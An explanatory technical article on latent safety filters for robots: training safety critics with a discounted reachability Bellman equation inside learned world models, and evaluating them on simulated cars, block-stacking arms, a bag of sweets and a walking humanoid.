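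Training for the hardware tests lasted 10,000 steps. The baseline's early-warning score was much higher than in simulation on flat ground, at 62%, but lower with the balls. The robot model, sensors and margins also changed, so these differences don't isolate the effect of longer training. The comparison with λ-Reachability is also less even here, because all its variants had extra training losses that the baseline lacked, including one that taught the network the correct sign from labels. Comparing λ = 0 with λ = 0.99 avoids this problem. The early-warning score rises from 74% to 81% on flat ground and from 41% to 74% with the balls.

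Chen and colleagues trained the safety values with only one random seed, so the spread they report doesn't show how much the results would vary if they repeated the training. Supervised learning on full recordings did slightly better than λ = 0.99 on both scores in every task, which suggests that the main benefit of λ-Reachability would come when recordings stop before the outcome is known. All the training data came from fixed policies in a physics simulator, so the experiments don't test whether λ-Reachability converges when the policy keeps changing or when a learned world model supplies the trajectories.

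## How is the value trained on imagined rollouts?

The program first learns a world model from recordings that include failures, and a classifier that distinguishes failures from safe situations. It then trains a critic and a safety policy inside the model using the discounted safety Bellman equation. Each imagined rollout starts from a real observation and lasts only 25 steps because the model's errors build up as it predicts further ahead. The critic can still learn about later failures because every training target includes the critic's value estimate for the next latent state.

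### The procedure

Nakamura and colleagues apply the discounted equation to latent states instead of physical ones:

V(z) = (1−γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over actions a of E[V(z′)] }

This is the *latent safety Bellman equation*, where z′ is the next latent state and E is the average over the world model's predictions of z′. A deterministic world model makes only one prediction, so the average drops out. Because the margin and the dynamics are both learned, even an exact solution would be the safety value of the model, and it would be accurate for the robot only to the extent that the model is.

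The critic is a network that estimates Q(z, a), the safety value of taking action a in latent state z, and V(z) is the highest Q over all actions. In outline, the version for continuous actions works like this:

```
PREPARE
  record trajectories, including failures
  label each observation as safe or failed
  train the encoder and the transition model
  train the margin ℓ on the labelled observations
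  freeze the encoder, the transition model and ℓ

REPEAT
  pick a random moment in a random recording
  z ← encoding of that moment

  25 times:
    a  ← π(z) + a little random noise
    z′ ← prediction of the transition model for (z, a)
    store (z, a, tanh ℓ(z), z′)
    z  ← z′

  for each transition (z, a, l, z′) in a random batch from the store:
    target ← (1−γ) l + γ min{ l, Q_slow(z′, π_slow(z′)) }
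    move Q(z, a) towards the target
    adjust π so that Q(z, π(z)) rises
  move Q_slow and π_slow slightly towards Q and π
```

Here π is the safety policy, and Q_slow and π_slow are copies of Q and π that change slowly so that the targets don't shift with every update. Nakamura and colleagues use γ = 0.9999. With margins of +1 and −1, a failure can then change the sign of the value up to 6,931 steps before it happens, at least in the exact solution.

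### Recording and labelling failures

The recordings have to include failures so that the classifier has examples of them and the transition model can learn which actions lead to one. Failures in simulation do no damage, and Nakamura and colleagues recorded 2,000 trajectories of random steering for their simulated car. A real robot needs a more deliberate mix of recordings. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) used 720 recordings to train a world model and a safety filter for a robot arm pulling blocks from a Jenga tower. The tower collapsed in 90 of them, the robot successfully extracted a block in 480, and in the other 150 it moved at random without touching anything. The model needs both successes and collapses to learn how a careful pull differs from a rough one. It can then generate any number of imagined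 collapses without anyone having to rebuild the tower.

A person then labels each image as safe or failed. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is much easier than giving each image a number for how close the robot is to failing. For example, anyone can see that sweets are lying on the table, but few people could say that a bag is 0.3 away from spilling. The labels don't indicate whether failure has become unavoidable, so the critic has to learn that from the dynamics.

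### Two kinds of world model

For the car and for a simulated arm that lifts blocks, Nakamura and colleagues use a *recurrent state-space model* (RSSM), the design used in DreamerV3. Its latent state combines a memory of 512 numbers, which a recurrent network updates at every step, with a random part. The memory is necessary because a single image doesn't show how fast something is moving or what the arm has just hidden from the camera. For the car, the random part is 32 numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution, so the full state has 544 dimensions, too many for a grid. For robot arms, Seo and colleagues replace the Gaussian numbers with 32 categorical variables of 32 classes each, which brings the total to 1,536.

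During training, an RSSM makes two estimates of each latent state. The first uses only the previous latent state and the action, and the second also uses the new camera image. The training loss rewards the second estimate for containing enough information to reconstruct the image, and penalises the difference between the two estimates. Imagined rollouts have no new images, so they use only the first estimate. The critic therefore learns from latent states predicted without images, but on the robot it scores latent states estimated with them. The penalty is essential because the critic can score these reliably only if the two estimates are similar.

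For the real robot arm and the bag of sweets, Nakamura and colleagues use DINO-WM, which learns only to predict how image features change. The features themselves come from DINOv2, a large vision network already trained on general images. Starting from a trained network helps because a few hundred or thousand robot recordings are not much data for training an image encoder from scratch.

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues describe a later version of this model that uses the newer DINOv3 features. The vision network divides each camera image into 256 patches and outputs 384 numbers for each. For each patch, the program joins the features from two cameras with 8 numbers for the gripper's position and 10 for the action, for a total of 786. A transformer with about 19 million parameters then predicts the next set from the last three time steps. Because the vision network never changes, the program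 can compute all the image features once, before training. Training the transformer took about 12 hours on one graphics card. For the margin and the critic, the program averages over the 256 patches, so these networks receive one vector of 786 numbers. This keeps them small but discards information about where things are in the image, except what the patch features already contain.

After this stage the program freezes the model. If the encoder kept changing, the latent states already stored would no longer match its current codes, and the critic would learn from a mixture of old and new ones.

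### From labels to a margin

The margin is a small network that takes a latent state and returns one number. Nakamura and colleagues train it with a *hinge loss*, which is the sum of two averages:

average over safe observations of max{0, δ − ℓ(z)}

average over failures of max{0, δ + ℓ(z)}

The loss is zero once every safe observation scores at least δ and every failure at most −δ. With δ = 0.75, which Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues use for this classifier, a safe observation that scores 0.2 adds a loss of 0.55, and a failure with the same score adds 0.95. A safe observation that scores 0.75 or more adds nothing. If δ were zero, the network could reach zero loss by scoring every observation zero. The loss averages the two groups separately so that safe observations don't outweigh failures when failures are rare.

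Before storing the score, the program passes it through the tanh function, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1 without changing its sign. The mathematical reason, according to Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, is that the Bellman equation is guaranteed to have exactly one solution only if the margin is bounded. Limiting the score also helps in practice, because large positive margins keep the value positive for longer as a failure approaches. The hinge loss allows a safe image to score 10 while a failure scores −1. With those raw scores and γ = 0.9999, the value would turn negative only about 950 steps before an unavoidable failure. After tanh, the scores are almost exactly 1 and −0.76, and the value turns negative about 5,700 steps ahead.

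During imagination, the program reaches latent states that correspond to no recorded image. The trained margin classifier labels these states instantly, which no person could do.

The research groups differ on whether the labels should also shape the latent state. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) distinguishes three designs: training a classifier on top of a finished world model, adding the labels to the world model's training loss, and training a separate encoder on the labels alone. The released code for the 2025 method, CMU-IntentLab's *Latent-space Reachability in Pytorch*, trains the classifier and the RSSM together. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues also use an RSSM for their simulated car, but block the classifier's training signal from reaching the encoder. The choice largely doesn't apply to DINO-WM, because its image features are fixed.

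### Why rollouts start from real observations

Each imagined rollout starts from a latent state, a vector of 544 numbers. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues get this state by encoding an observation from the recordings, which guarantees that it is of a kind the model was trained on. Most such vectors don't correspond to any situation. If the program drew one at random, the transition model would have to predict from an input unlike anything in its training data, and the critic would learn from that prediction.

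It also helps to start rollouts at random moments of a recording, as CMU-IntentLab does. Suppose a bag spills 60 steps into a recording. If every rollout started at the beginning and lasted 25 steps, none would reach that spill, and the critic might rarely be trained on spills at all. With random starts, some rollouts begin just before the spill, where the safety policy can learn which movements still prevent it. Random starts also train the critic on some states that a good safety policy would never reach by itself. A filter needs accurate values there because a careless task policy or a human operator may well take the robot to such states.

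The rollouts are short because each prediction becomes the input for the next, so errors can accumulate. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of producing a badly wrong latent state. After 25 steps, 78% of rollouts would still be sound, but after 500 steps, fewer than 1% would. With a limit of 25 steps, every transition in the store begins at most 24 predictions away from a real observation. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues found long predictions from their model so unreliable that they stopped after 8 steps.

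Each component of the safety policy's actions must also stay within about one standard deviation of its average in the recordings. This rules out violent movements that were rare or absent in the model's training data, but also any emergency manoeuvre that requires such a movement.

### How 25 steps can teach a longer-range value

The training target for a transition uses only the current margin and the critic's estimate for the next latent state, wherever the transition falls in the rollout. Rollout length isn't part of the target, so it affects which latent states the rollouts reach but not how far into the future the critic's estimates can extend.

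Suppose a failure becomes unavoidable 60 steps before it happens, the margin is +1 until the failure and −1 afterwards, and the critic initially assigns a safe value to every state. Some rollouts start 20 steps before the failure and reach it, so the critic learns that states up to 20 steps before the failure have a value close to −1. Other rollouts start 40 steps before the failure and stop 15 steps short of it. They never reach the failure, but the critic already assigns low values to their last few states, and bootstrapping carries those low values back to their first state. Rollouts that start 60 steps before the failure then extend the low values back to that point in the same way. In the exact solution, the value 60 steps before the failure is −0.99.

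This works only if the program treats the end of a rollout as an interruption. If it treated the last state as terminal and used the margin there as the final value, a rollout that started 60 steps before the failure would end at +1, and the critic would learn only a 25-step safety value. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues and Seo and colleagues avoid this mistake because their targets have no special case for the last step.

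The rollouts also have to overlap. If no recording covers the stretch between 40 and 20 steps before the failure, the program may never visit those states, and the critic can only estimate their values from similar ones. Bootstrapping doesn't remove the model's errors either, because the low value is still passed back through 60 predicted transitions, although no single rollout contains them all. Starting afresh from real observations prevents errors from building up within a rollout, but if the model makes every bag slightly too sturdy, all 60 transitions contain the same mistake.

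The usual test with a simulated car reveals little about how well bootstrapping works. In the version that Seo and colleagues use, the car moves at 1 m/s, turns at up to 1.25 radians per second and has to avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m. A car heading straight for the obstacle can still turn away until it is about half a metre from the edge. If it turns just too late, it hits the obstacle within 0.73 seconds, or 15 time steps. The rollouts last up to 20 steps, so a single one can cover the whole period from when the crash becomes unavoidable to the crash itself. A slow failure, such as a bag gradually slipping out of a gripper, would depend much more on bootstrapping.

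### Updating the critic and the policy

For discrete actions, the program doesn't need a separate policy. The simulated car can turn left, turn right or go straight, so the critic returns a value for each, and the action with the highest value is the safest. Nakamura and colleagues train this critic with double Q-learning, which reduces the bias from picking the highest of several noisy estimates.

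A robot arm's actions are continuous. In the bag task, an action has seven components, which control movement, rotation and the gripper, so trying just ten settings of each would require ten million evaluations for every target. Nakamura and colleagues instead use the *deep deterministic policy gradient* (DDPG) algorithm, which trains a second network, the actor, to output the safest action directly. Because the critic is a differentiable function of the action, the program can calculate how a small change in each component would alter the safety value. It then adjusts the actor's weights to move the actor's action in the direction that raises the value.

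The actor will exploit any mistake in the critic. If the critic overrates a strange twisting movement, the actor learns to make it, and the critic's next targets then contain the inflated value. Imagined rollouts correct some of these mistakes by trying the twist inside the world model and using the predicted outcome, but they can't correct a mistake that the model also makes.

Both algorithms are *off-policy*, which means they can learn from transitions that an earlier version of the policy produced. They can therefore reuse each imagined transition in many updates, which saves a lot of computing time when every prediction requires running a large transformer.

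### When the next state is uncertain

An RSSM predicts a distribution for the next latent state. Its spread reflects both real randomness and what the cameras can't see. In the bag task, for instance, the robot doesn't know where in the bag the sweets are, so the same lift may or may not spill them.

The latent safety Bellman equation averages the values of the possible next states before it takes the minimum. With the two-valued margin from the earlier example, an action with a 90% chance of leading to a value of +1 and a 10% chance of leading to −1 has a value of +0.8, so a filter that intervenes at zero will allow it. A 10% chance of a spill may be too high, and the risk can also accumulate over several actions. If the robot has to take six such actions in a row, each with an independent 10% chance of permanent failure, it will fail 47% of the time. With γ close to 1, the value at the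 start is still about +0.06, and it becomes negative only if the robot has to take a seventh such action.

In practice, the program takes the minimum before averaging, whereas the equation averages first. The model samples one next state for each stored transition, and the target is the minimum of the current margin and that state's value. The critic then learns the average of these targets. Suppose the current margin is 0.5 in the same example. The equation gives min{0.5, 0.8} = 0.5, but the sampled targets are 0.5 in nine cases out of ten and −1 in the tenth, which averages 0.35. (Both figures ignore the tiny effect of γ.) The sampled version is never less cautious than the equation, but here it is still far from rejecting the action. If the current margin is 1, both give 0.8.

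The average is convenient because a single sample gives an unbiased estimate of it. A worst case is harder to learn because samples can miss it. If the chance of failure is 10%, ten samples would include no failures about a third of the time. A strict worst case also wouldn't make sense for a Gaussian prediction, which gives every latent state some small probability, including those that show a spill.

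Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their version of the equation optimises for the expected violation, and they cite several more cautious methods. One, by Chapman and colleagues, uses *conditional value-at-risk*, the average over only the worst outcomes. In the example, the worst 10% of outcomes have an average value of −1, the worst 15% have an average of −0.33, and the worst 20% have an average of 0. A designer who looks only at the worst 15% would therefore reject the action. RAMBO, by Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, trains the transition model to make predictions that are bad for the policy but still fit the recordings. Two other cited methods are RESPO, which estimates the probability of failure separately, and a reachability certificate that accounts for the model's uncertainty. Seo and colleagues didn't test any of these methods inside a latent safety filter.

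These methods all handle cases where the model predicts several possible outcomes but can't determine which will occur. They don't help when the model gives a wrong prediction with high confidence. That case calls for a penalty on unfamiliar predictions.

### How this differs from Dreamer's usual training

Dreamer also imagines short rollouts from encoded observations and uses a critic to estimate what comes afterwards. But its critic estimates a sum of rewards, so a designer who wants safe behaviour has to choose a penalty for failure. Seo and colleagues trained a DreamerV3 policy to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, giving it 10 points for succeeding, −10 for dropping a block, and smaller rewards for progress. Without a filter, the policy succeeded in 58% of trials and failed in 41%. Counting only the two large terms, it averaged +1.7 points per trial, more than the 0 points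 for leaving the blocks alone. A safety policy gets no reward for success, so nothing in its objective offsets the risk of touching the blocks. This makes it suitable as a fallback, although it is useless for the task itself.

The minimum also works better when a failure later disappears from the model's predictions. For example, sweets might spill in an imagined rollout and vanish from the predicted scene a few steps later. The rewards then look normal again, and in a sum, enough of them can make up for the spill. With the minimum, every state that leads inevitably to the spill keeps its low value regardless of what follows, and only the states after the spill wrongly look safe.

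The two methods also differ in where their data come from. DreamerV3 alternates between acting in the real environment and updating its model. If the policy learns behavior that works only in imagination, it will soon carry out that behavior in the real environment, and the new recordings will correct the model. CMU-IntentLab trains the model entirely on recordings made beforehand, with failure labels and no task rewards. It notes that new rollouts in the environment could be added in principle. That would be risky for a safety policy, because the robot would learn about its mistakes by making them. Without new rollouts, however, nothing corrects the model in the situations to which the safety policy steers the robot.

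### Later versions of the recipe

The basic training method has changed little. *When World Models Lie* (2026) still starts from a margin classifier, the discounted equation, and a critic and safety policy trained together inside the world model. Most changes have been to the learning algorithm, the margin or the choice of imagined actions.

For robot arms, Seo and colleagues replace DDPG with *soft actor-critic*. Its policy picks actions partly at random and earns a bonus for varying them, so it keeps exploring instead of settling early on one response. The bonus is in the actor's loss but not in the critic's target, so it doesn't directly inflate the safety values. Seo and colleagues also use two critics and raise γ from 0.85 to 0.9999 during training.

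Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues change which actions the critic is trained on. In the original method, the imagined actions come from the safety policy. If this policy learns never to grasp the bag, the critic is trained on almost no grasps, yet the filter must evaluate them when the task policy proposes them. Half of the new rollouts therefore follow the task policy. For these rollouts, the program also stores the task policy's next action. A target that uses this action measures how safe it is to continue the task. Continuing can't be safer than switching to the best possible safety policy. The mixture should make the critic more accurate for ordinary actions, but its values no longer exactly match the definition of a safety value.

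The same paper replaces the hinge loss, because a classifier's margin tends to jump from one level to another at the edge of the failure set. The value then stays almost the same for every action until shortly before failure, which gives a filter little basis for preferring one action to another. The new loss has three parts:

- It pushes the average score of safe latent states up and that of failures down.
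- It penalises the margin for changing faster or more slowly than a chosen rate along straight lines between safe and failed latent states.
- It keeps a hinge loss with δ = 0, so that the sign still matches the labels.

The resulting margin falls gradually as the system approaches failure, even though the examples are labeled only "safe" or "failed". The loss only spreads this change evenly between the examples, so whether the margin reflects the true distance from failure depends on how the latent space is arranged.

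In *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025), the user supplies an image of a situation to avoid, so there is no fixed failure set. A small extra network converts this image and the current latent state into a form suited to comparison, and the margin is minus their similarity. During training, images picked at random from the recordings each serve in turn as the failure, so a single critic learns to handle many constraints. The similarity always lies between −1 and 1, and a threshold determines how similar counts as failed. The user can change the threshold without retraining, because subtracting a constant from the margin everywhere lowers every term in the Bellman equation, and so the value, by the same constant. Comparing the old value with the new threshold therefore gives the same answer as solving the problem again with a shifted margin.

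*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (Li, 2026) combines soft actor-critic with a six-layer transformer that predicts frozen DINO features for a Unitree G1 humanoid. The actions are only the robot's forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate, and a separate controller moves the joints. The margin needs no classifier because it is the distance to the nearest obstacle, measured by a simulated laser scanner, minus a safety distance. The design uses the same equation and a similar latent state, but Li describes the world model as optional. The critics train on stored transitions in what the thesis calls an online stage, so they don't depend on long chains of imagined steps. When the filter runs, the transformer can predict the result of a proposed action one step ahead.

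The table compares the settings of the versions that train on imagined rollouts.

| Version | World model | Learning algorithm | Steps per rollout | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and colleagues, car | RSSM | Double Q-learning | 25 | 0.9999 |
| Nakamura and colleagues, robot arm | RSSM in simulation, DINO-WM on the real robot | DDPG | 25 | 0.9999 |
| Seo and colleagues, car | RSSM | Double Q-learning | 20 | 0.9999 |
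| Seo and colleagues, robot arm | RSSM | Soft actor-critic | 30 | 0.85 rising to 0.9999 |
| Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, robot arm | DINO-WM | Deterministic actor with one critic | 8 | 0.995 |

The last row combines the shortest rollouts with the lowest final γ. With margins of +1 and −1 and a γ of 0.995, the value function can reveal an unavoidable failure at most 138 steps ahead. That is still 17 times the length of a rollout, so the value depends on bootstrapping for most of that range.

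## How accurate are the learned values, and do they prevent failures?

In the one test with a known exact solution, a critic trained in imagination gave the correct sign for about 98% of states. Filters built on such critics also prevent many failures in harder tasks, but far from all. The latent filter cut failures by about a quarter in the largest simulated manipulation test and by nearly two thirds in a real-robot test with 15 runs per condition. Nobody can check the learned values in these tasks, because there is no exact solution to compare them with.

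### A car with a known answer

Nakamura and colleagues started with the simulated car that has to avoid a round obstacle. Its true state has only three variables, two for position and one for heading, so a grid solver can compute the safety value almost exactly. The world model learned from the 2,000 recordings of random steering, each at most five seconds long, which contained camera images and the car's heading but not its position. The simulator labelled the failures automatically.

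For comparison, a second critic learned from the true state, the true dynamics and the exact margin, using the same algorithm and settings. The table gives each outcome as a share of all states tested.

| | Latent critic | True-state critic |
|---|---|---|
| Safe state judged safe | 75.9% | 77.1% |
| Unsafe state judged safe (false safe) | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Safe state judged unsafe (false unsafe) | 2.1% | 0.8% |
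| Unsafe state judged unsafe | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| F1 score | 0.984 | 0.987 |

The *F1 score* combines the fraction of states judged safe that really are safe with the fraction of safe states that the critic finds. It is 1 for a perfect critic. Working from images barely lowered the score.

The two critics made different kinds of mistakes, however. Only 22% of the states are unsafe, so a false-safe share of 0.3% means that the latent critic missed about 1.4% of the unsafe states, while the true-state critic missed 5%. The latent critic also rejected more of the safe states, 2.7% compared with 1.0%. The latent critic's mistakes are preferable for a safety filter, but they don't show that images are better than the true state. The latent critic may have learned a slightly enlarged obstacle, or the difference may be due to chance in training. Nakamura and colleagues attribute any shortfall of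 the latent critic to the world model, since everything else was the same, but it is hard to identify the cause of gaps this small.

A high F1 score is also easier to reach in this test than it looks, because most unsafe states are inside the obstacle, where the current margin already gives the right answer. The obstacle covers 0.79 m². The car's minimum turning radius is 0.8 m, so for any given heading, the area in front of the obstacle where a crash is unavoidable adds only about 0.32 m². A critic that recognised the obstacle perfectly but could not predict crashes would still label about 71% of the unsafe states correctly and have an F1 score of about 0.96. The false-safe share is more informative. It would be about 6.4% for that critic but was 0.3% for the latent critic, which therefore did learn to predict crashes.

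For the second test, Nakamura and colleagues ran each learned safety policy from 250 states in which the exact controller can avoid the obstacle. The latent policy avoided it from 240 of them and the true-state policy from 246. The latent policy therefore crashed in 4% of the cases where a crash was avoidable, even though its critic rarely mistook an unsafe state for a safe one. This can happen because a policy has to rank the available actions correctly at every step, and two actions can both have values with the right sign but be in the wrong order.

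### Why the right sign isn't enough

The F1 score depends only on the sign of the value. A critic that assigned +0.9 to every safe state and −0.9 to every unsafe one would score a perfect 1, even though it would give the same value to a car about to pass the point of no return and a car driving away from the obstacle. The score therefore doesn't show whether a state with a value of 0.4 is any safer than one with a value of 0.2.

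This matters because filters often use a positive threshold, in which case the size of the value determines when they take over. When the margin is a classifier's output, that size need not reflect any physical distance. Agrawal and colleagues calibrate the threshold for their similarity margin on labelled pairs of images, then apply the same threshold to the value, assuming the critic's errors are small. Calibrating the value directly would require examples labelled by whether failure was still avoidable, which can't be determined from a photograph.

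Some filters correct the task policy's action gradually instead of switching between two policies. These filters depend even more on how the value changes from state to state, and Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues developed their smoother margin for them.

### Lifting a block from between two others

In a harder simulation, a robot arm has to lift a green block that sits closely between two red ones. A run fails if either red block falls over. The arm may touch, push and even tilt the red blocks, so a minimum-distance rule would not help.

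In one recorded sequence, the value function flags a failure before the classifier does. The arm hits the red blocks, which start to tip at step 14 and are lying on the table at step 28. Nakamura and colleagues show images from the sequence, and the classifier marks only the last one as a failure. The value is already negative at step 14, when the blocks are still nearly upright but certain to fall.

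Nakamura and colleagues trained the task policy with DreamerV3, rewarding it for lifting the block and penalizing it for knocking over a red one. They tried several weightings of these terms to get a good policy. At each step, the filter predicted the next latent state for the proposed action and allowed the action if that state's value was above 0.4. They also tested SQRL, the failure-probability critic, using the same world model and classifier. They ran each method 50 times, shifting the blocks by up to 5 cm in each direction.

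| Method | Lifted without failure | Red block fell | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter reduced failures from 18 of 50 runs to 10 of 50 without leaving any task unfinished. With so few runs, this is limited evidence that the filter helps. If the filter had no effect and the runs were independent, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance more than one time in ten. The true failure rate with the filter could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%.

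Seo and colleagues got firmer evidence from a larger test of the same kind of filter, running each method from 1,000 random starting positions in their three-block task. The latent filter lowered the failure rate from 41% to 30% and raised the success rate by ten percentage points, while overriding only about 7% of the actions. Chance can't explain a difference of that size over so many runs. But the effect is smaller than in the 50-run test, and nearly three quarters of the failures remained.

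Nakamura and colleagues believe their filter sometimes allows an unsafe action in simulation because the world model predicts the wrong outcome. Wrong predictions would also explain how a critic can be accurate for the car but miss many failures in manipulation, where contact between objects is much harder to predict than a car's turn.

### Was the comparison with SQRL fair?

SQRL used stricter thresholds than the latent filter. With margins of +1 and −1, a risk P converts to a safety value V = 1 − 2P, so the latent filter's threshold of 0.4 corresponds to a risk of 0.3. SQRL's risk thresholds of 0.1 and 0.05, equivalent to safety values of 0.8 and 0.9, are one third and one sixth of that risk.

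The learned margins are not exactly +1 and −1. With δ = 0.75 and a perfectly trained classifier, the hinge loss and the tanh function would keep the size of every margin between 0.64 and 1. The latent filter's threshold would then correspond to a risk between 0.14 and 0.37, which is still looser than either SQRL setting.

SQRL's strict threshold could well explain its unfinished tasks. At a threshold of 0.05, small errors in the estimated risk are enough to make the filter block ordinary movements, and SQRL left 35 of its 50 runs unfinished. Nakamura and colleagues describe SQRL as extremely sensitive to its threshold, since halving it raised the unfinished share from 4% to 70%. However, they report results for the latent filter at only one threshold, so the comparison doesn't show that the latent filter is less sensitive. An equivalent test would raise the latent filter's threshold from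 0.8 to 0.9.

If the two critics were equally good, blocks should have fallen in fewer runs with SQRL, the stricter filter, but it had 14 and 11 failures against the latent filter's 10. Loosening SQRL's threshold to 0.3 would probably move its failures towards the unfiltered policy's 18. At 0.05, SQRL was strict enough to prevent most lifts, yet blocks still fell in 11 runs. Either its risk estimates were too low in some dangerous states, or its fallback policy knocked over blocks itself, a problem that changing the threshold would not fix.

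The differences in fallen blocks are only one and four runs out of 50, though, and could easily be due to chance. The stronger result is that the latent filter completed 40 tasks, while the SQRL setting with about as many failures completed four. Whether SQRL could match this at some threshold between 0.1 and 0.3 is unknown.

A fairer comparison would first make the filters equally strict. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* does this by setting each filter's threshold on a separate set of hazardous actions, so that every filter accepts about the same share of them, and then counting the safe actions each filter refuses. In a simulated maze, the same filter refused 4% of safe actions when allowed to accept 20% of hazardous ones, 16% when allowed to accept 2%, and 28% when allowed to accept 0.2%. These filters were classifiers trained directly on labelled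 outcomes rather than safety values from a Bellman equation, but the method works for any score.

It does require labels for which actions were hazardous. In the maze, the simulator produced these by braking after every action and checking whether the ball hit anything. There is no equally simple way to determine whether a robot with a bag of sweets could still have avoided a spill.

### An open bag of sweets

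The real-robot test used a Franka arm and an open bag of Skittles, and any spill counted as a failure. Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on 1,300 recordings. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, picked up the bag cleanly in 150 and spilled sweets in the other 150.

A human operator first controlled the arm. Without the filter, the operator lifted the bag quickly by its closed end, and the sweets fell out. With the filter, the value dropped below the threshold during the same movement, and the safety policy stopped the lift. When the operator held the closed end and moved the bag from side to side, the filter slowed the movement but didn't stop it. The filter also allowed the operator to lift the bag by its open end, which keeps the sweets inside. It had evidently learned more than to avoid the bag or one particular grip.

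The next tests applied the same filter to two *diffusion policies*, networks that generate a robot's movements by refining random noise step by step. With the weaker policy, spills fell from 11 of 15 runs to 4. If the filter had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 3% of the time. The stronger policy already handled the bag well, and the filter didn't impede it. This matters because a filter could also prevent spills by stopping the robot from picking up the bag.

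Four spills in 15 runs is still a high failure rate, and with so few runs the true rate could be from about 11% to 52%. The count also doesn't separate minor spills from serious ones. Nakamura and colleagues report that the filter occasionally lets one or two sweets fall, mainly, they think, because the robot can't see where the sweets are inside the bag. A more serious spill occurred when the open end of the bag was hidden from both cameras.

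These runs test the value function, the fallback policy and the threshold together. When sweets fall out of the bag, the critic may have assigned a safe value to an unsafe state, or the fallback policy may have made the wrong movement after a timely warning. Separate tests could distinguish these two failures for the car because the exact solution was known, but a person watching the video of the bag can't be sure when the spill became unavoidable.

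### A walking humanoid

Li's tests on the Unitree G1 humanoid provide less evidence about learning in imagination, because the critics were trained on stored transitions instead of imagined rollouts, but they show how well a latent safety value works on a very different robot.

In simulation, the robot had to walk between random points in a 7 by 6 m area. Most layouts had one or two blue bins near the direct path, and one in ten had none. The task controller ignored obstacles and steered the robot towards the goal at up to 0.5 m/s. Li compared filters that used a camera, a laser scanner or both in what the thesis calls a large number of random layouts.

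Li tested the real robot in ten fixed layouts with a bin directly in its path, so the unfiltered controller always hit the bin. Li tested the filters as trained in simulation, then again after further training on 157 recordings of a person steering the robot by remote control. Each cell gives successes, then collisions.

| Filter | Simulation | Real robot, before further training | Real robot, after further training |
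|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% / 49% | 0 / 10 | 0 / 10 |
| Camera | 72% / 30% | 2 / 8 | 4 / 5 |
| Camera, world model | 74% / 27% | 2 / 8 | 5 / 4 |
| Laser scanner | 79% / 20% | 5 / 3 | 7 / 1 |
| Laser scanner, world model | 75% / 23% | 5 / 2 | 7 / 1 |
| Both sensors | 79% / 18% | 6 / 2 | 8 / 1 |
| Both sensors, world model | 82% / 19% | 6 / 2 | 8 / 1 |

A successful run has no collisions, so the simulated success and collision percentages in each row should add up to at most 100. In the row without a filter they add up to 104, which is more than rounding can explain, so small differences in that column mean little.

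The large differences are still informative. With both sensors, the filter cut simulated collisions by almost two thirds without slowing the robot. The average speed was 0.42 m/s, slightly higher than without a filter, although the safety policy was in control 29% of the time. In layouts without bins, the filtered robot took almost the same path as the unfiltered one, so the filter was reacting to obstacles rather than to the room itself.

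The camera filter did much worse on the real robot than in simulation, colliding in eight of ten runs when transferred directly. The laser scanner has an advantage because the margin is a distance, which the scanner measures directly. A critic given only camera features has to infer distances, and real images differ from simulated ones in lighting and other details. Adding the camera to the scanner produced only one more successful run, and looking one step ahead with the world model changed the result by at most one run in any comparison.

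The filters prevented collisions more reliably than they kept the robot out of the failure set, which Li defined as everything within 1 m of an obstacle. In simulation, even the filter with both sensors let the robot's centre come within 0.84 m of the nearest bin's centre on average, so many runs must have entered the failure set. In most of them the robot still missed the bin, because the failure set extended well beyond it. A large safety distance can therefore keep an error in the learned value from causing a collision. There is no such buffer when failure is labelled only as "spilled" or "not spilled", as with the bag of sweets.

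## What happens when the world model imagines wrongly?

When the world model is wrong, the safety value is wrong too, even if the critic solves the Bellman equation perfectly. An error in the margin carries over to the value without growing, but small errors in the predicted dynamics can add up to a large error in the value. The value may be too optimistic or too pessimistic, depending on what the training data lack. One remedy is to treat unfamiliar predictions as failures during training, and another is to lower the value at run time when predictions don't match what the robot observes. Both prevent many failures, but they also stop the robot from taking some safe actions.

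### How errors spread to the value

Suppose first that the predictions are perfect but the learned margin is wrong by up to e at every state. Each margin along a trajectory is then off by at most e, so the lowest one is too, however long the trajectory. Since this holds for every policy, the best result any policy can achieve also shifts by at most e. In a discounted sum, by contrast, an error of e in every reward can shift the total by e/(1−γ), or 100e at γ = 0.99.

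The same limit applies with discounting. Let D be the largest difference between the discounted values for the two margins. The discounted equation gives

D ≤ (1−γ)e + γ max{e, D}

If D were larger than e, the right-hand side would be smaller than D, which is impossible. So D is at most e.

This helps only if e is small everywhere. If a classifier mistakes one kind of spill for a safe scene, it may output +1 instead of −0.8, which makes e 1.8, almost the whole range of possible values.

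Now suppose the margin is right but the predictions are wrong. Let η be the largest effect of a single wrong prediction, measured as the difference in true discounted value between the predicted next state and the real one. If we update the true value function once using the model's predictions, no value changes by more than γη. The earlier limit on value errors, r/(1−γ) for a Bellman error of r, then gives a largest possible error of

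γη / (1−γ)

A slow drift is enough to reach this limit. Suppose a cup slides 1 mm per step towards the edge of a tray whatever the robot does, but the world model predicts that it will stay still. The margin is the cup's distance to the edge, and it becomes increasingly negative after the cup passes the edge. For a cup 50 mm from the edge, the value in the model is +50. The true discounted value at γ = 0.99 is −49, because the 1 mm errors add up to 99 mm after discounting.

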